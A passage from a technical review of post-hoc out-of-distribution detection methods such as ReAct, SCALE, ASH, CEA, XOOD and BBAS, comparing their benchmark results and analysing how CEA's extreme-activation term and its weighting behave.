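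### VRA and the search for the best function

Clipping is only one way to transform an activation. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked which function g would best separate familiar from unfamiliar activations while changing the familiar ones as little as possible. They minimise

E_ID[(g(a) − a)²] − 2λ(E_ID[g(a)] − E_OOD[g(a)])

where a is an activation, E_ID and E_OOD are averages over familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and λ sets how much separation counts against the change. The best value of g can be found for each a separately, by setting the derivative to zero:

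g(a) = a + λ(1 − p_OOD(a) / p_ID(a))

Here p_ID(a) and p_OOD(a) are the densities of the value a on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The function lowers a value by λ if it is twice as common on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, and raises it by λ/2 if it is half as common.

Histograms for ImageNet and three of the OOD sets suggested lowering both small and large activations and raising those in between. VRA approximates this with two thresholds: it sets activations below the lower one to zero, caps activations at the upper one, and leaves the rest unchanged. A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant to activations between the thresholds. With the ResNet-50 and OOD sets that Sun and colleagues used, VRA reached an average FPR95 of 25.49% and an AUC of 94.57%, and VRA+ reached 23.31% and 94.97%.

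The formula for g gave an FPR95 of 3.50% with the true densities of each OOD set and 13.09% with densities estimated from 1% of the images. These figures show the value of having advance information about the unfamiliar images, information that is unavailable when a detector is in use. The function is also optimal only for this objective, which concerns average activations and does not account for how the last layer weights them.

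In the VRA experiments, ReAct also worsened detection on some networks. On a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, ReAct raised the FPR95 of the energy score from 54.33% to 67.81%, while VRA lowered it to 32.99%. The version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation showed the same pattern, so batch normalisation alone does not determine whether clipping helps.

### ASH: removing most activations

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took nearly the opposite approach to ReAct. Their method, ASH, keeps an input's largest activations and sets the rest to zero, often as many as 90% of them. The threshold is a percentile of that input's own activations, so ASH needs no statistics from the training data. It has three versions:

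- ASH-P leaves the surviving activations as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that they add up to the original total.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(Q/Qₚ), where Q is the sum of all the activations before pruning and Qₚ is the sum of the survivors.

On the same ImageNet test, ASH-P had an FPR95 of 50.32%, only slightly better than plain energy. ASH-B reached 22.73% and ASH-S 22.80%. Most of the gain therefore came from how ASH changes the surviving activations, although the three versions also used different pruning percentages (60%, 65% and 90%). Djurisic and colleagues did not explain why ASH worked, and invited others to find out.

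### SCALE: rescaling without removal

In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the benefit of ASH-S to the factor exp(Q/Qₚ). Their method, SCALE, multiplies all activations by this factor without removing any.

The ratio Q/Qₚ depends on how evenly an input's activations are spread across units. When a few units account for most of the total, Qₚ is almost as large as Q, and the factor is close to e, its minimum for ReLU features. The factor is larger when many units contribute. Xu and colleagues assume that activations follow Gaussians with negative values set to zero, and that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for familiar inputs. Under these assumptions they prove that, for some range of percentiles, the top activations make up a smaller share of the total on familiar inputs, which therefore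 get the larger factor.

Take two inputs with ten activations each, both adding up to 10. The familiar one has two activations of 2 and eight of 0.75. The unfamiliar one has two of 4 and eight of 0.25. The total after each operation is a rough guide to the size of the logits:

| Operation | Familiar total | Unfamiliar total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Clip at 2 (ReAct) | 10 | 6 |
| Keep only the top two (ASH-P) | 4 | 8 |
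| Keep the top two and rescale them (ASH-S) | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| Rescale all ten (SCALE) | 121.8 | 34.9 |

Pruning alone makes unfamiliar inputs look more familiar, but rescaling more than offsets this effect. On the ImageNet test, SCALE lowered average FPR95 to 20.05%.

Pruning activations does not always hurt detection. In the original ASH experiments, ASH-P raised the AUC from 86.17% with plain energy to 89.04%. Xu and colleagues concluded that pruning always hurts after finding that the AUC fell steadily as they pruned more of a ResNet-50's activations. SCALE can change the predicted class when two logits are close, because it multiplies Wh(x) but not the offsets b. Accuracy is therefore not guaranteed to be preserved, as Xu and colleagues claimed it was, although the measured accuracy stayed at 76.18%.

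They also used the factor in a training method, ISH, which fine-tunes a network for ten more epochs and gives more weight to images with a large factor when it updates the last layer. On unfamiliar classes that resemble ImageNet's, this lowered the FPR95 of SCALE from 59.76% to 55.73%. Ten epochs of ordinary training lowered it only to 59.25%, so the extra training time alone does not explain the gain.

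### ActSub: separating what the classifier uses

A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 penultimate units but only 1,000 logits. Changes along at least 1,048 independent directions in the feature space therefore have no effect on the logits, but they can change which activations exceed a threshold. For example, if a logit is the sum of two activations, the vectors (2, 2) and (4, 0) both give a logit of 4. Clipping each activation at 2 leaves the first logit at 4 but reduces the second to 2.

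ActSub, from Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separates the two kinds of direction before reshaping. A singular value decomposition of W ranks the directions by how strongly they affect the logits. ActSub divides the ranking so that, on training data, the parts of the feature vector on either side have about the same average length. It then computes two scores:

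- For the decisive part, which matters most to the logits, it applies SCALE or another reshaping method and takes the energy.
- For the insignificant part, which hardly matters, it measures the cosine similarity to the most similar vectors in a random tenth of the training set.

The final score multiplies the two, with an exponent on one of them that Zöngür and colleagues tune on validation data.

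The two parts fail on different images. Reshaping the decisive part gave an FPR95 of 6.7% on iNaturalist and 43.5% on textures, while the similarity score for the insignificant part gave 42.8% on iNaturalist and 8.5% on textures. Together they averaged 15.14% over the four OOD sets, with an AUC of 96.74%. Because the insignificant part works well on textures, the features must contain evidence of unfamiliarity that logit-based scores cannot use. However, the detector needs access to training data.

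### Catalyst: statistics from before pooling

Catalyst, from Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, works on the same grids of values as DAVIS, before the network averages them. It takes the mean, maximum or standard deviation of each unit's grid, clips it at a limit c and adds up the results:

γ = ∑ᵢ min(fᵢ, c)

where fᵢ is the chosen statistic for unit i. It then multiplies an existing familiarity score, such as the negative energy, by γ. A strong overall response makes an input look more familiar, but the clipping prevents a few extreme units from producing that response on their own.

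Hassan and colleagues report that Catalyst combined with ReAct reached an FPR95 of 17.02% on the ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 21.89% for SCALE in the same experiments. This is a relative reduction of 22.25%, or 4.87 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Catalyst with ReAct reached 13.19%, compared with 19.65% for the best earlier combination. The gains were marginal in distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and the experiments include only convolutional networks.

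Adding γ to the score worked about as well as multiplying by it, but on some networks this required a clipping limit at or below the 1st percentile of familiar values. Hassan and colleagues judged the additive version too fragile for general use.

### Are large activations noise or signal?

ReAct treats the largest activations as noise, while ASH keeps them and discards the rest. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) draw on both ideas in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, citing findings that unfamiliar inputs trigger abnormally high activations and that a network still classifies well after losing up to 90% of its weakest activations. Their method, LTS, leaves the features unchanged and multiplies the logits by (S₁/S₂)², where S₁ is the sum of all the activations and S₂ is the sum of the top 5%.

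SCALE and LTS enlarge strong activations while ReAct clips them, but the two approaches have similar effects. SCALE and LTS enlarge an input's logits least when a few strong units dominate the activation vector, and ReAct removes the most activation from those same inputs. In the example with ten activations, both approaches move the unfamiliar input's score below the familiar one's. Experiments on the ResNet-50 also suggest that they exploit the same pattern, since adding ReAct to LTS only lowered the FPR95 from 19.92% to 19.74%.

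ReAct differs from SCALE and LTS when all the activations grow together. If a mis-scaled patient record makes every activation a hundred times larger, the ratios in SCALE and LTS stay the same, so the logits still grow a hundredfold (apart from the offsets). ReAct keeps the logits within a fixed range.

Which operation helps on photographs depends on the shape of the activation vector. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted each image's activations by size and averaged the sorted vectors over each dataset. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the strongest activations were higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar images, and the weaker activations were lower. This is direct evidence that a few units can rise while most fall, which would reconcile the conflicting measurements of feature size on ImageNet. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18,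 the strongest activations were lower on unfamiliar images and the weaker activations were higher.

That reversal would explain why ReAct gains so little on CIFAR-10 and why SCALE can do harm there. In the same study, SCALE lowered the AUC of the energy score on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 90.0% to 85.2%. But in the SCALE experiments, the method had improved FPR95 from 26.55% to 12.57% on a different CIFAR-10 network, a DenseNet-101. That type of network had activation distributions similar to those of the ImageNet ResNet-50 in the VRA experiments, so the architecture seems to matter as well as the data.

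Guglielmo and Masana also tested SCALE's assumption that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for familiar inputs. The assumption failed in three of four standard setups, but SCALE improved the AUC in three of the four, so the assumption does not reliably predict whether scaling will help.

The RAS method discards the sizes of an input's activations and keeps only their order. It replaces the largest activation with the average largest activation on familiar data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every input ends up with the same set of values, and only their assignment to units differs. On ImageNet, a version that only lowers activations increased the average AUC of the energy score by 2.01 points, a version that only raises them increased it by 2.17, and the full method increased it by 2.86.

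These experiments cast doubt on the explanation that clipping works by lowering the logits of unfamiliar inputs more. When RAS only lowered activations, the average negative energy fell by 0.99 on ImageNet and by 0.47 on the unfamiliar images, so the averages moved closer together. Detection improved because the scores became less spread out. Their standard deviation fell from 4.38 to 3.29 on ImageNet, and from an average of 2.48 to 1.96 on the unfamiliar images. This shows that a detector can improve even as the gap between the averages shrinks, although RAS is not the same operation as ReAct.

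### Comparisons on current benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5, a widely used benchmark, divides OOD sets into near-OOD, whose images resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, whose images differ more. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O. These are FPR95 values for energy-based detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50, alongside the results on the four sets from the ReAct experiments:

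| Method | Four original sets | OpenOOD, near | OpenOOD, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 58.4 | 68.6 | 38.4 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 66.8 | 26.3 |
| VRA | 25.5 | not reported | not reported |
| ASH-S | 22.8 | 62.0 | 16.9 |
| SCALE | 20.1 | 59.8 | 16.5 |
| LTS | 19.9 | 59.3 | 16.9 |
| Catalyst with ReAct | 17.0 | not reported | not reported |
| ActSub with SCALE | 15.1 | 52.6 | 14.3 |

ReAct hardly helps with near-OOD images, and even ActSub accepts more than half of them as in-distribution. The figures come from several papers that tuned their methods differently. OpenOOD supplies a separate set of OOD images for choosing thresholds, whereas ReAct, VRA and Catalyst used noise. Hassan and colleagues avoided OpenOOD partly for this reason and partly because it leaves out some difficult OOD sets.

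The ranking changes on other networks. Guglielmo and Masana compared the methods with the energy score on several architectures, using tuned settings for all but RAS, which has nothing to tune. These are average AUCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 90.0 | 80.2 | 84.0 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
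| ReAct | 89.3 | 80.5 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH-S | 82.9 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 81.3 | 90.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 90.2 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

SCALE is the best of these methods on the ResNet-50, but it makes the energy score worse at detecting unfamiliar images on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. On ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, ASH-S usually scores unfamiliar images as more familiar than ImageNet's own.

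The penultimate features of these two networks can be negative, which breaks the scaling factor. Suppose the top activations add up to 5 and the rest to −4. Q/Qₚ is then 1/5, or 0.2, whereas with ReLU features it is always at least 1. If the rest add up to −6, the ratio is −0.2 and the factor shrinks the activations instead of enlarging them. LTS avoids this by setting negative features to zero before it computes the factor. Its AUC on ViT-B/16 was 83.1% over the four original sets, compared with 64.1% for SCALE.

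### Clipping in Transformers

Clipping still works when features are negative, but it may help less. In the VRA experiments, ReAct raised the energy score's AUC on ViT-B/16 from 74.3% to 80.7% but lowered FPR95 only from 67.4% to 65.0%, compared with a 27-point drop on ResNet-50 with the same OOD sets. Guglielmo and Masana found a much larger FPR95 drop for ViT-B/16 on the OpenOOD sets than the VRA experiments did, from 88.5% to 66.2%, so the size of the benefit depends on the test.

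The energy score is also a weak baseline for ViT-B/16. In the LTS experiments, clipping activations with ReAct improved on energy alone, but plain MSP did better still, with an AUC of 83.1% against ReAct's 81.8%.

ReAct limits activations only from above, so it leaves large negative values untouched. Xu and colleagues adapted their method, VRA, to clip features at both −1 and 1 and multiply those in between by 1.5. This raised the AUC on ViT-B/16 to 85.8%. The original VRA sets all low values to zero. It reached only 34.6% in the LTS experiments, presumably because it erased every negative feature.

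Results for other Transformers are harder to trust. The LTS paper gives the AUC of ReAct on Swin-S, another vision transformer, as 87.0% in one table, 72.3% in another and 64.9% in a chart.

### What clipping discards

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that capping activations "may lose useful information". Once an activation exceeds the limit c, its size no longer affects the score. If c is 1, activations of 1.1 and 1,000 both become 1, although the first is ordinary and the second is strong evidence that something is wrong.

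This matters most for inputs that can be arbitrarily extreme. As the scaling error in a patient record grows, more of the record's activations reach the limit, until the clipped vector and therefore the score stop changing. The final score may be high or low. In the three-unit example, an input that drives every unit to the limit has clipped activations of (1, 1, 1), logits of 4 and 1, and an energy of −4.05. The familiar input has an energy of −3.38 after clipping, so the detector would rate the extreme input as more familiar. "Tests on patient records" reports how ReAct performs on real records.

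The objection is weaker for photographs, because many activations from familiar images also exceed ReAct's limit, so exceeding it is only weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar. The results on ImageNet show that removing the excess can help a detector more than it hurts. A detector can still compute its score as usual, from clipped or unclipped features, and separately record how far the original activations went beyond the familiar range.

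## Measuring extreme activations and adding them to the score

A cutoff τ splits any activation vector into two parts:

h(x) = min(h(x), τ) + max(h(x) − τ, 0)

ReAct keeps the first part and discards the second. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method, CEA (capturing extreme activations), measures the length of the second part and treats that length as evidence that the input is unfamiliar. CEA leaves the features and the original score unchanged.

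### The formula and its two conditions

CEA computes

new score = f(x) + λg(x), with g(x) = ‖max(h(x) − τ, 0)‖₂

where f is any existing novelty score, λ is a weight, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. The activations are already available from the pass through the network that produces f, so the extra term costs almost nothing to compute.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues require that g be no larger on familiar inputs than on OOD inputs, and that it grow as overconfidence increases, for example when the scaling factor α rises.

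If the first condition holds for a pair of inputs, adding g preserves a correct ranking, because an OOD input with a higher f and at least as high a g as the familiar input also has a higher sum. The condition fails for some pairs in real data, since a few familiar inputs exceed any practical cutoff and many OOD inputs do not.

ReLU networks satisfy the second condition far from the data. On the last stretch of a ray, no ReLU activation can fall, because it would eventually reach zero and the unit would switch off. Each activation therefore stays constant or grows at a constant rate, so g never decreases. The paper measures the penultimate layer because it proves that certainty in the limit requires an unbounded activation there (see "Where extreme activations come from").

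The term g is not enough by itself. It is zero for every OOD input whose activations stay below τ, so it cannot separate those inputs from familiar ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also considered flagging an input as OOD whenever g exceeds a threshold, and using f only for the remaining inputs. They preferred the sum because the threshold would be an extra parameter.

### Setting the cutoff and the weight

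Both τ and λ come from a validation set of familiar data. To set τ, CEA takes the 99.9th percentile of the activations in that set for tabular data, or the 99.999th for images, and multiplies it by 1.1. It doesn't use the largest activation because a single outlier could push the cutoff so high that even OOD inputs would stay below it.

The weight is

λ = γ |∑ f(x) / ∑ g(x)|

where both sums run over the validation inputs and γ is 1 in the main experiments. This gives the added term the same average size on validation data as f. The absolute value is necessary because many novelty scores, including energy, are usually negative. A negative λ would make extreme inputs look more familiar.

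Suppose a network has four penultimate units and τ is 1.65:

| Activation | Excess over τ |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.25 |
| 3.2 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

Then g = √(0.25² + 1.55²) = 1.57. If f is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability, with a validation average of 0.10, and g averages 0.002, the weight λ is 0.10 / 0.002 = 50 and the added term λg is about 78.5. Since f cannot exceed 1, the added term determines how this input ranks.

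### Why the correction acts almost like an alarm

The consequences in this part are an analysis of the formulas, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not discuss them.

In the example, an excess of only 0.02 in a single unit adds 1 to the score, as much as the entire range of f. CEA then behaves much like the trigger that its designers decided against. Nearly every input that exceeds τ ranks above all those that don't, and f only orders the inputs that stay below τ.

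The way CEA sets λ makes this likely in general. The added term, averaged over all validation inputs, equals the average size of f, but only inputs that exceed τ receive it. The correction therefore grows as fewer familiar inputs exceed τ. If 1% of validation inputs exceed it, their average correction is 100 times the average size of f.

Detection then depends mostly on how many inputs cross the cutoff. Suppose 1% of familiar inputs and 80% of OOD inputs cross it. In 79.2% of random familiar-OOD pairs, only the OOD input crosses, and CEA ranks those pairs correctly. The AUC would be about 79.6% even if f misranked every pair in which neither input crosses. The results on the scaled eICU records are consistent with this. At α = 1,000, CEA raised the AUCs of MSP, energy and ReAct from 13.2%, 13.2% and 76.1% to 93.6%.

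The formula for λ fails if no validation activation exceeds τ, because it then divides by zero. This can easily happen with images. A validation set of 5,000 images and a layer of 64 units give 320,000 activations, of which only about three lie above the 99.999th percentile. If none of those three is more than 10% above it, λ is undefined. If just one is, a single photograph determines the weight:

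| Excess of the only activation above τ | Average g | λ for an average f of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00004 | 2,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.000004 | 25,000 |

For a score based on MSP, the difference hardly matters, since either weight is large enough to override f.

The weight λ also changes when a constant is added to f. The scores 1 − MSP and −MSP rank all inputs identically, but if the first averages 0.10, the second averages −0.90, and the same g gives weights of 50 and 450. A constant that brought the average of f to zero would reduce λ to zero and remove the correction. Using the standard deviation of f instead of its average would solve this, because adding a constant doesn't change the standard deviation.

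A small λ does the most harm with scores that have no lower limit, such as energy. As one activation grows, the energy falls at a rate of w_max, the unit's largest weight, while the added term rises at a rate of λ. A more extreme input therefore looks more unfamiliar only if λ is larger than w_max. If w_max is 0.5 and the average g is 0.002, an average energy of −3 gives a λ of 1,500, which is more than enough, but an average energy of −0.0005 gives a λ of 0.25, so extreme inputs still look familiar.

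One result looks like an example of this. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, CEA raised the AUC for images with one scaled variable from 14.3% to 90.0% with MSP, but only from 3.9% to 4.4% with energy. However, the cause may be something else. The paper does not report the average scores, and an average energy of zero would be unusual because the largest logit would have to average zero or less.

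The percentile is computed over individual activations, but a detector rejects whole inputs. If a layer has 256 units with independent activations, about 23% of familiar inputs have at least one activation above the 99.9th percentile. The factor of 1.1 lowers this share, as does any tendency for large activations to occur in the same inputs. But if more than 5% of familiar inputs still receive a correction larger than the whole range of f, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs lies above every uncorrected score. The detector then accepts any input whose activations all stay below τ, however uncertain the prediction is. FPR95 would reveal this problem, but the paper measures detection only by AUC, which can stay high regardless.

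### Changing the percentile, the weight and the norm

Azizmalayeri and colleagues varied the percentile and γ on the retinal dataset and found that CEA improved detection over a wide range of both, though they recommend tuning them for the best results. A higher percentile made it safer to add CEA to any score, but it can also let overconfident OOD inputs stay below the cutoff. With the percentile at 99.9, a larger γ gave better results. They advise against a large γ unless the cutoff is set carefully, because a large γ also magnifies false alarms.

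This is limited evidence for the default settings. The dataset has only 1,151 examples, and the percentile test used γ = 10, while the main experiments used γ = 1.

They also replaced the ℓ2 norm in g with two alternatives. The ℓ0 norm counts the units above τ, and the ℓ1 norm adds up their excesses. These are the AUCs with α = 1,000, next to the value of each norm in the four-unit example:

| Norm | Value in the example | MSP, eICU | Energy, eICU | MSP, retinal data | Energy, retinal data |
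|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| ℓ1 | 1.80 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| ℓ2 | 1.57 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 88.3 |

Counting the units above the cutoff works almost as well as measuring how far they exceed it, as we would expect if CEA acts mainly as an alarm. But the test covers only very large scaling errors, and the size of the excess could matter more for smaller ones.

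CEA's first author presents it as a methodological improvement in a doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026). The thesis also includes studies of how distribution shift affects intensive-care benchmarking and the prediction of falls.

### XOOD, an earlier method based on extreme values

*XOOD* (Berglind, Das and colleagues, 2022), published two years before CEA, also used extreme values to detect unfamiliar images. It records the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, taken over all units and all positions in the image, so a network with 30 activation layers yields 60 numbers per image. In XOOD, these values count as extreme even if they are not unusual, whereas in CEA an activation is extreme only if it exceeds a cutoff set on familiar data.

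In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the maxima of familiar images formed a single peak in each layer. The maxima of OOD images could fall on either side of that peak, so an image can stand out because its strongest response is unusually weak. This agrees with the measurements in which unfamiliar images produced smaller features than familiar ones. CEA misses images whose strongest response is this weak, because g is zero when every activation is below τ.

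XOOD first transforms the extreme values to make their distributions more symmetrical, then standardises each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simpler version, XOOD-M, computes a regularised Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((m − μ)ᵀ (M + C·I)⁻¹ (m − μ))

Here m contains the image's extreme values, μ and M are their mean and covariance on correctly classified training images, and I is the identity matrix. Berglind and colleagues found that C = 10 worked well for all their networks and datasets.

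The constant C keeps directions with very little variation from dominating the distance. With C = 0, a direction with a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100 and one with a variance of 5 gets 0.2. With C = 10, the weights are 0.100 and 0.067, so the result is much closer to an ordinary distance. The distance counts values that are too low as much as values that are too high.

The second version, XOOD-L, trains a logistic regression on the extreme values and needs no OOD images. Berglind and colleagues created training examples from familiar images by rotating them or making similar changes, mixing pairs of images, adding noise and blurring. They labelled each result by whether the network classified it correctly. A single coefficient for a layer's maximum could penalise high values or low values, but not both. XOOD-L therefore splits each extreme value into the amount above its average on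 familiar images and the amount below it, and fits a coefficient for each.

These are the average FPR95 values for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN:

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Gram | XOOD-L | XOOD-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 55.7 | 8.6 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| DenseNet | 51.8 | 15.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

XOOD did best even though the Mahalanobis detector had access to samples of the OOD data. It was also much faster than the other feature-based methods. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34, XOOD-M added 37% to the time needed to process an image, compared with 1,298% for Mahalanobis and 1,880% for Gram.

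The averages leave out the task of telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart, where XOOD is weak. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the AUCs were:

| Network | MSP | XOOD-L | XOOD-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 77.1 | 71.0 | 63.9 |
| DenseNet | 75.9 | 65.0 | 43.1 |

Berglind and colleagues argue that this is not necessarily a fault. The pickup trucks and wolves in CIFAR-100 resemble the trucks and dogs in CIFAR-10, and a model that rejected every close relative of its classes would generalise poorly. This is a fair point about what a detector should reject, but MSP separated the two datasets better, so the networks' outputs contained information that the extreme values lacked.

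XOOD's results on ImageNet also depended on the kind of OOD image. These are AUCs for a ResNet-50:

| OOD images | Energy | ReAct | XOOD-L | XOOD-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.7 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 84.6 |
| SUN | 86.8 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 84.8 |
| Places | 84.2 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 75.9 |
| Textures | 86.8 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.5 | 85.8 | 100 | 100 |

XOOD was better than ReAct at detecting textures and noise, and worse at detecting plants and scenes. ReAct had an AUC of 85.8% on noise, but at the usual threshold, where it accepted 95% of ImageNet images, it also accepted all the noise.

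Berglind and colleagues tested which measurements XOOD needs. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, XOOD-M had an average AUC of 98.4% with both minima and maxima, 98.2% with only the minima and 97.4% with only the maxima. Replacing these extremes with the ℓ2 norm of each layer's values lowered the average AUC to 93.7%. XOOD-M penalises a maximum that is too low as well as one that is too high, so this experiment does not test one-sided measurement.

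### Measuring on one side or both

Adding a lower cutoff to CEA would achieve little in a ReLU network, because units often output zero, the lowest possible value, even on familiar inputs. A weak response can be detected from other quantities, such as the largest activation in the layer, the length of the feature vector or the values before the ReLU, which XOOD uses. A lower cutoff would be more useful in networks whose penultimate-layer features can be strongly negative.

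Two-sided limits predate both methods. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that records the range of values each unit in one layer takes on the training data. These ranges form a box in the feature space, and the monitor checks whether a new input's features fall inside it. A single box around all the data would contain much empty space, so the monitor uses several smaller ones.

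Separate limits for each unit can also catch unusually high activations that fall below CEA's single cutoff, τ. Suppose τ is 1.65 and one unit never exceeds 0.2 on familiar data. Its output can rise to 1.6, eight times its normal maximum, without adding anything to g.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns this yes-or-no check into a novelty score. The method, BBAS, divides the training images of each class into clusters and fits a box to each cluster. For each box of a new image's predicted class, it either counts the features that fall outside their intervals or adds up how far outside they fall. The lowest result among these boxes is the image's score. The count resembles CEA with the ℓ0 norm, and the total distance resembles CEA with the ℓ1 norm.

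A graded score is necessary because familiar images often fall outside small boxes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which BBAS divides into about 71 clusters (the square root of 5,000) of about 71 images each. If a new image is a typical member of a cluster, each of its features has a 1 in 72 chance of being higher than all 71 training values, and the same chance of being lower. With 512 features, about 14 would fall outside their intervals even though the image is familiar.

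The count and the distance again gave similar results. On far-OOD images, the count had an AUC of 94.5% for CIFAR-10 and 88.0% for CIFAR-100, and the distance had 95.2% and 87.3%. Both did better than the nearest-neighbour score, which had 93.0% and 82.4%. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the count had 77.5%, lower than nearest neighbours at 80.2% and MSP at 80.3%.

Using only the predicted class's boxes worked less well on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Averaging the counts over all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, raised the far-OOD AUC from 91.8% to 95.1% and the near-OOD AUC from 75.5% to 78.6%. SCALE still did slightly better, at 96.5% and 81.4%.

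BBAS would miss some inputs that CEA catches easily. Like Mahalanobis++, BBAS divides the penultimate vector by its length, and it does the same with the vectors of minima and maxima from earlier layers. Making all of these values a hundred times larger therefore has no effect on BBAS, but CEA's g would be very large for such an input. Yahiaoui and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation makes BBAS less sensitive to changes in magnitude.

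Catalyst, by contrast, treats a large overall response as evidence that an input is familiar. The two methods are compatible because Catalyst clips each unit's contribution, while CEA counts only the excess above its cutoff. An input can have a weak overall response and a few extreme units, and both methods would then treat it as more novel.

The CEA experiments do not include XOOD, and the main comparisons in the BBAS paper do not include CEA. Neither paper provides a direct test of whether a two-sided version of CEA would detect more out-of-distribution inputs.

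### Which layers to measure

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also applied CEA to every layer at once. They divided each layer's result by its number of units, summed the results and repeated the test with α = 1,000. Every score did better with the penultimate layer alone on eICU, but many did better with all the layers on the retinal data. The penultimate layer alone was better on average across the two datasets.

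Checking more layers gives both OOD and familiar inputs more chances to exceed a cutoff. If 1% of familiar inputs exceed the cutoff in any one layer, and the layers are independent, 4.9% exceed at least one of five cutoffs. When a single exceedance is enough to flag an input as OOD, the added layers must catch enough additional OOD inputs to make up for the extra false alarms.

Yahiaoui and colleagues found a similar trade-off in images. These are the AUCs of BBAS as they added convolutional layers to the penultimate one:

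| Layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Plus the last one | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Plus the last two | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Plus the last four | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and small textures. These differ between CIFAR-100 and house numbers, for example, but CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share them, so limits on the earlier layers' activations add mostly noise to the score when separating those two datasets. This may also be why XOOD, which uses every activation layer, detects images of noise and textures so well but separates the two CIFAR datasets so poorly.

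In Catalyst, Hassan and colleagues also found that earlier layers carried a weaker signal, with a large overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, also studied which layer to use for confidence scores, in large pretrained vision models. They applied each model's final classification step to its intermediate layers and measured the confidence at each. The final layer was usually the best single layer, and any gains from using another were small and inconsistent. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, but made little difference to vision transformers trained on class labels.

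Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the combination of layers whose scores on familiar images had the lowest entropy, which required no OOD data. For the CLIP model ViT-B/32, this lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 45.6% to 29.0%. For ViT-B/16, another CLIP model, the average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but the FPR95 on SUN rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Low entropy only means that familiar images get similar scores, and unfamiliar images may get those scores too.

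In convolutional networks, the result also depends on whether activations are measured before or after the network averages each unit's grid of values. CEA measures them after averaging, so it can miss a strong local response. On a 7 by 7 grid, a response at one position has to reach 49 times τ to bring the average up to τ by itself. Measuring each unit's maximum before averaging would catch such a response. But in their work on DAVIS, Hassan and colleagues found that in most units these maxima were higher for familiar images than for textures. A one-sided term that counts only high maxima could therefore raise the novelty scores of familiar images, while a two-sided measure could use the textures' low maxima as evidence of novelty.

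## Tests on patient records

Patient records can contain wrong values of almost any size, which makes them a natural test for CEA. The main experiments reuse a design from *Trust Issues*, so they share its weaknesses.

### Wrong values and unfamiliar patients

Ulmer and colleagues started from 14 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pH and glucose. They divided each patient's first 48 hours into seven overlapping windows and computed six statistics per window: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and number of measurements. This produced 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features. The MIMIC-III data covered 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital, and the eICU data covered 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States.

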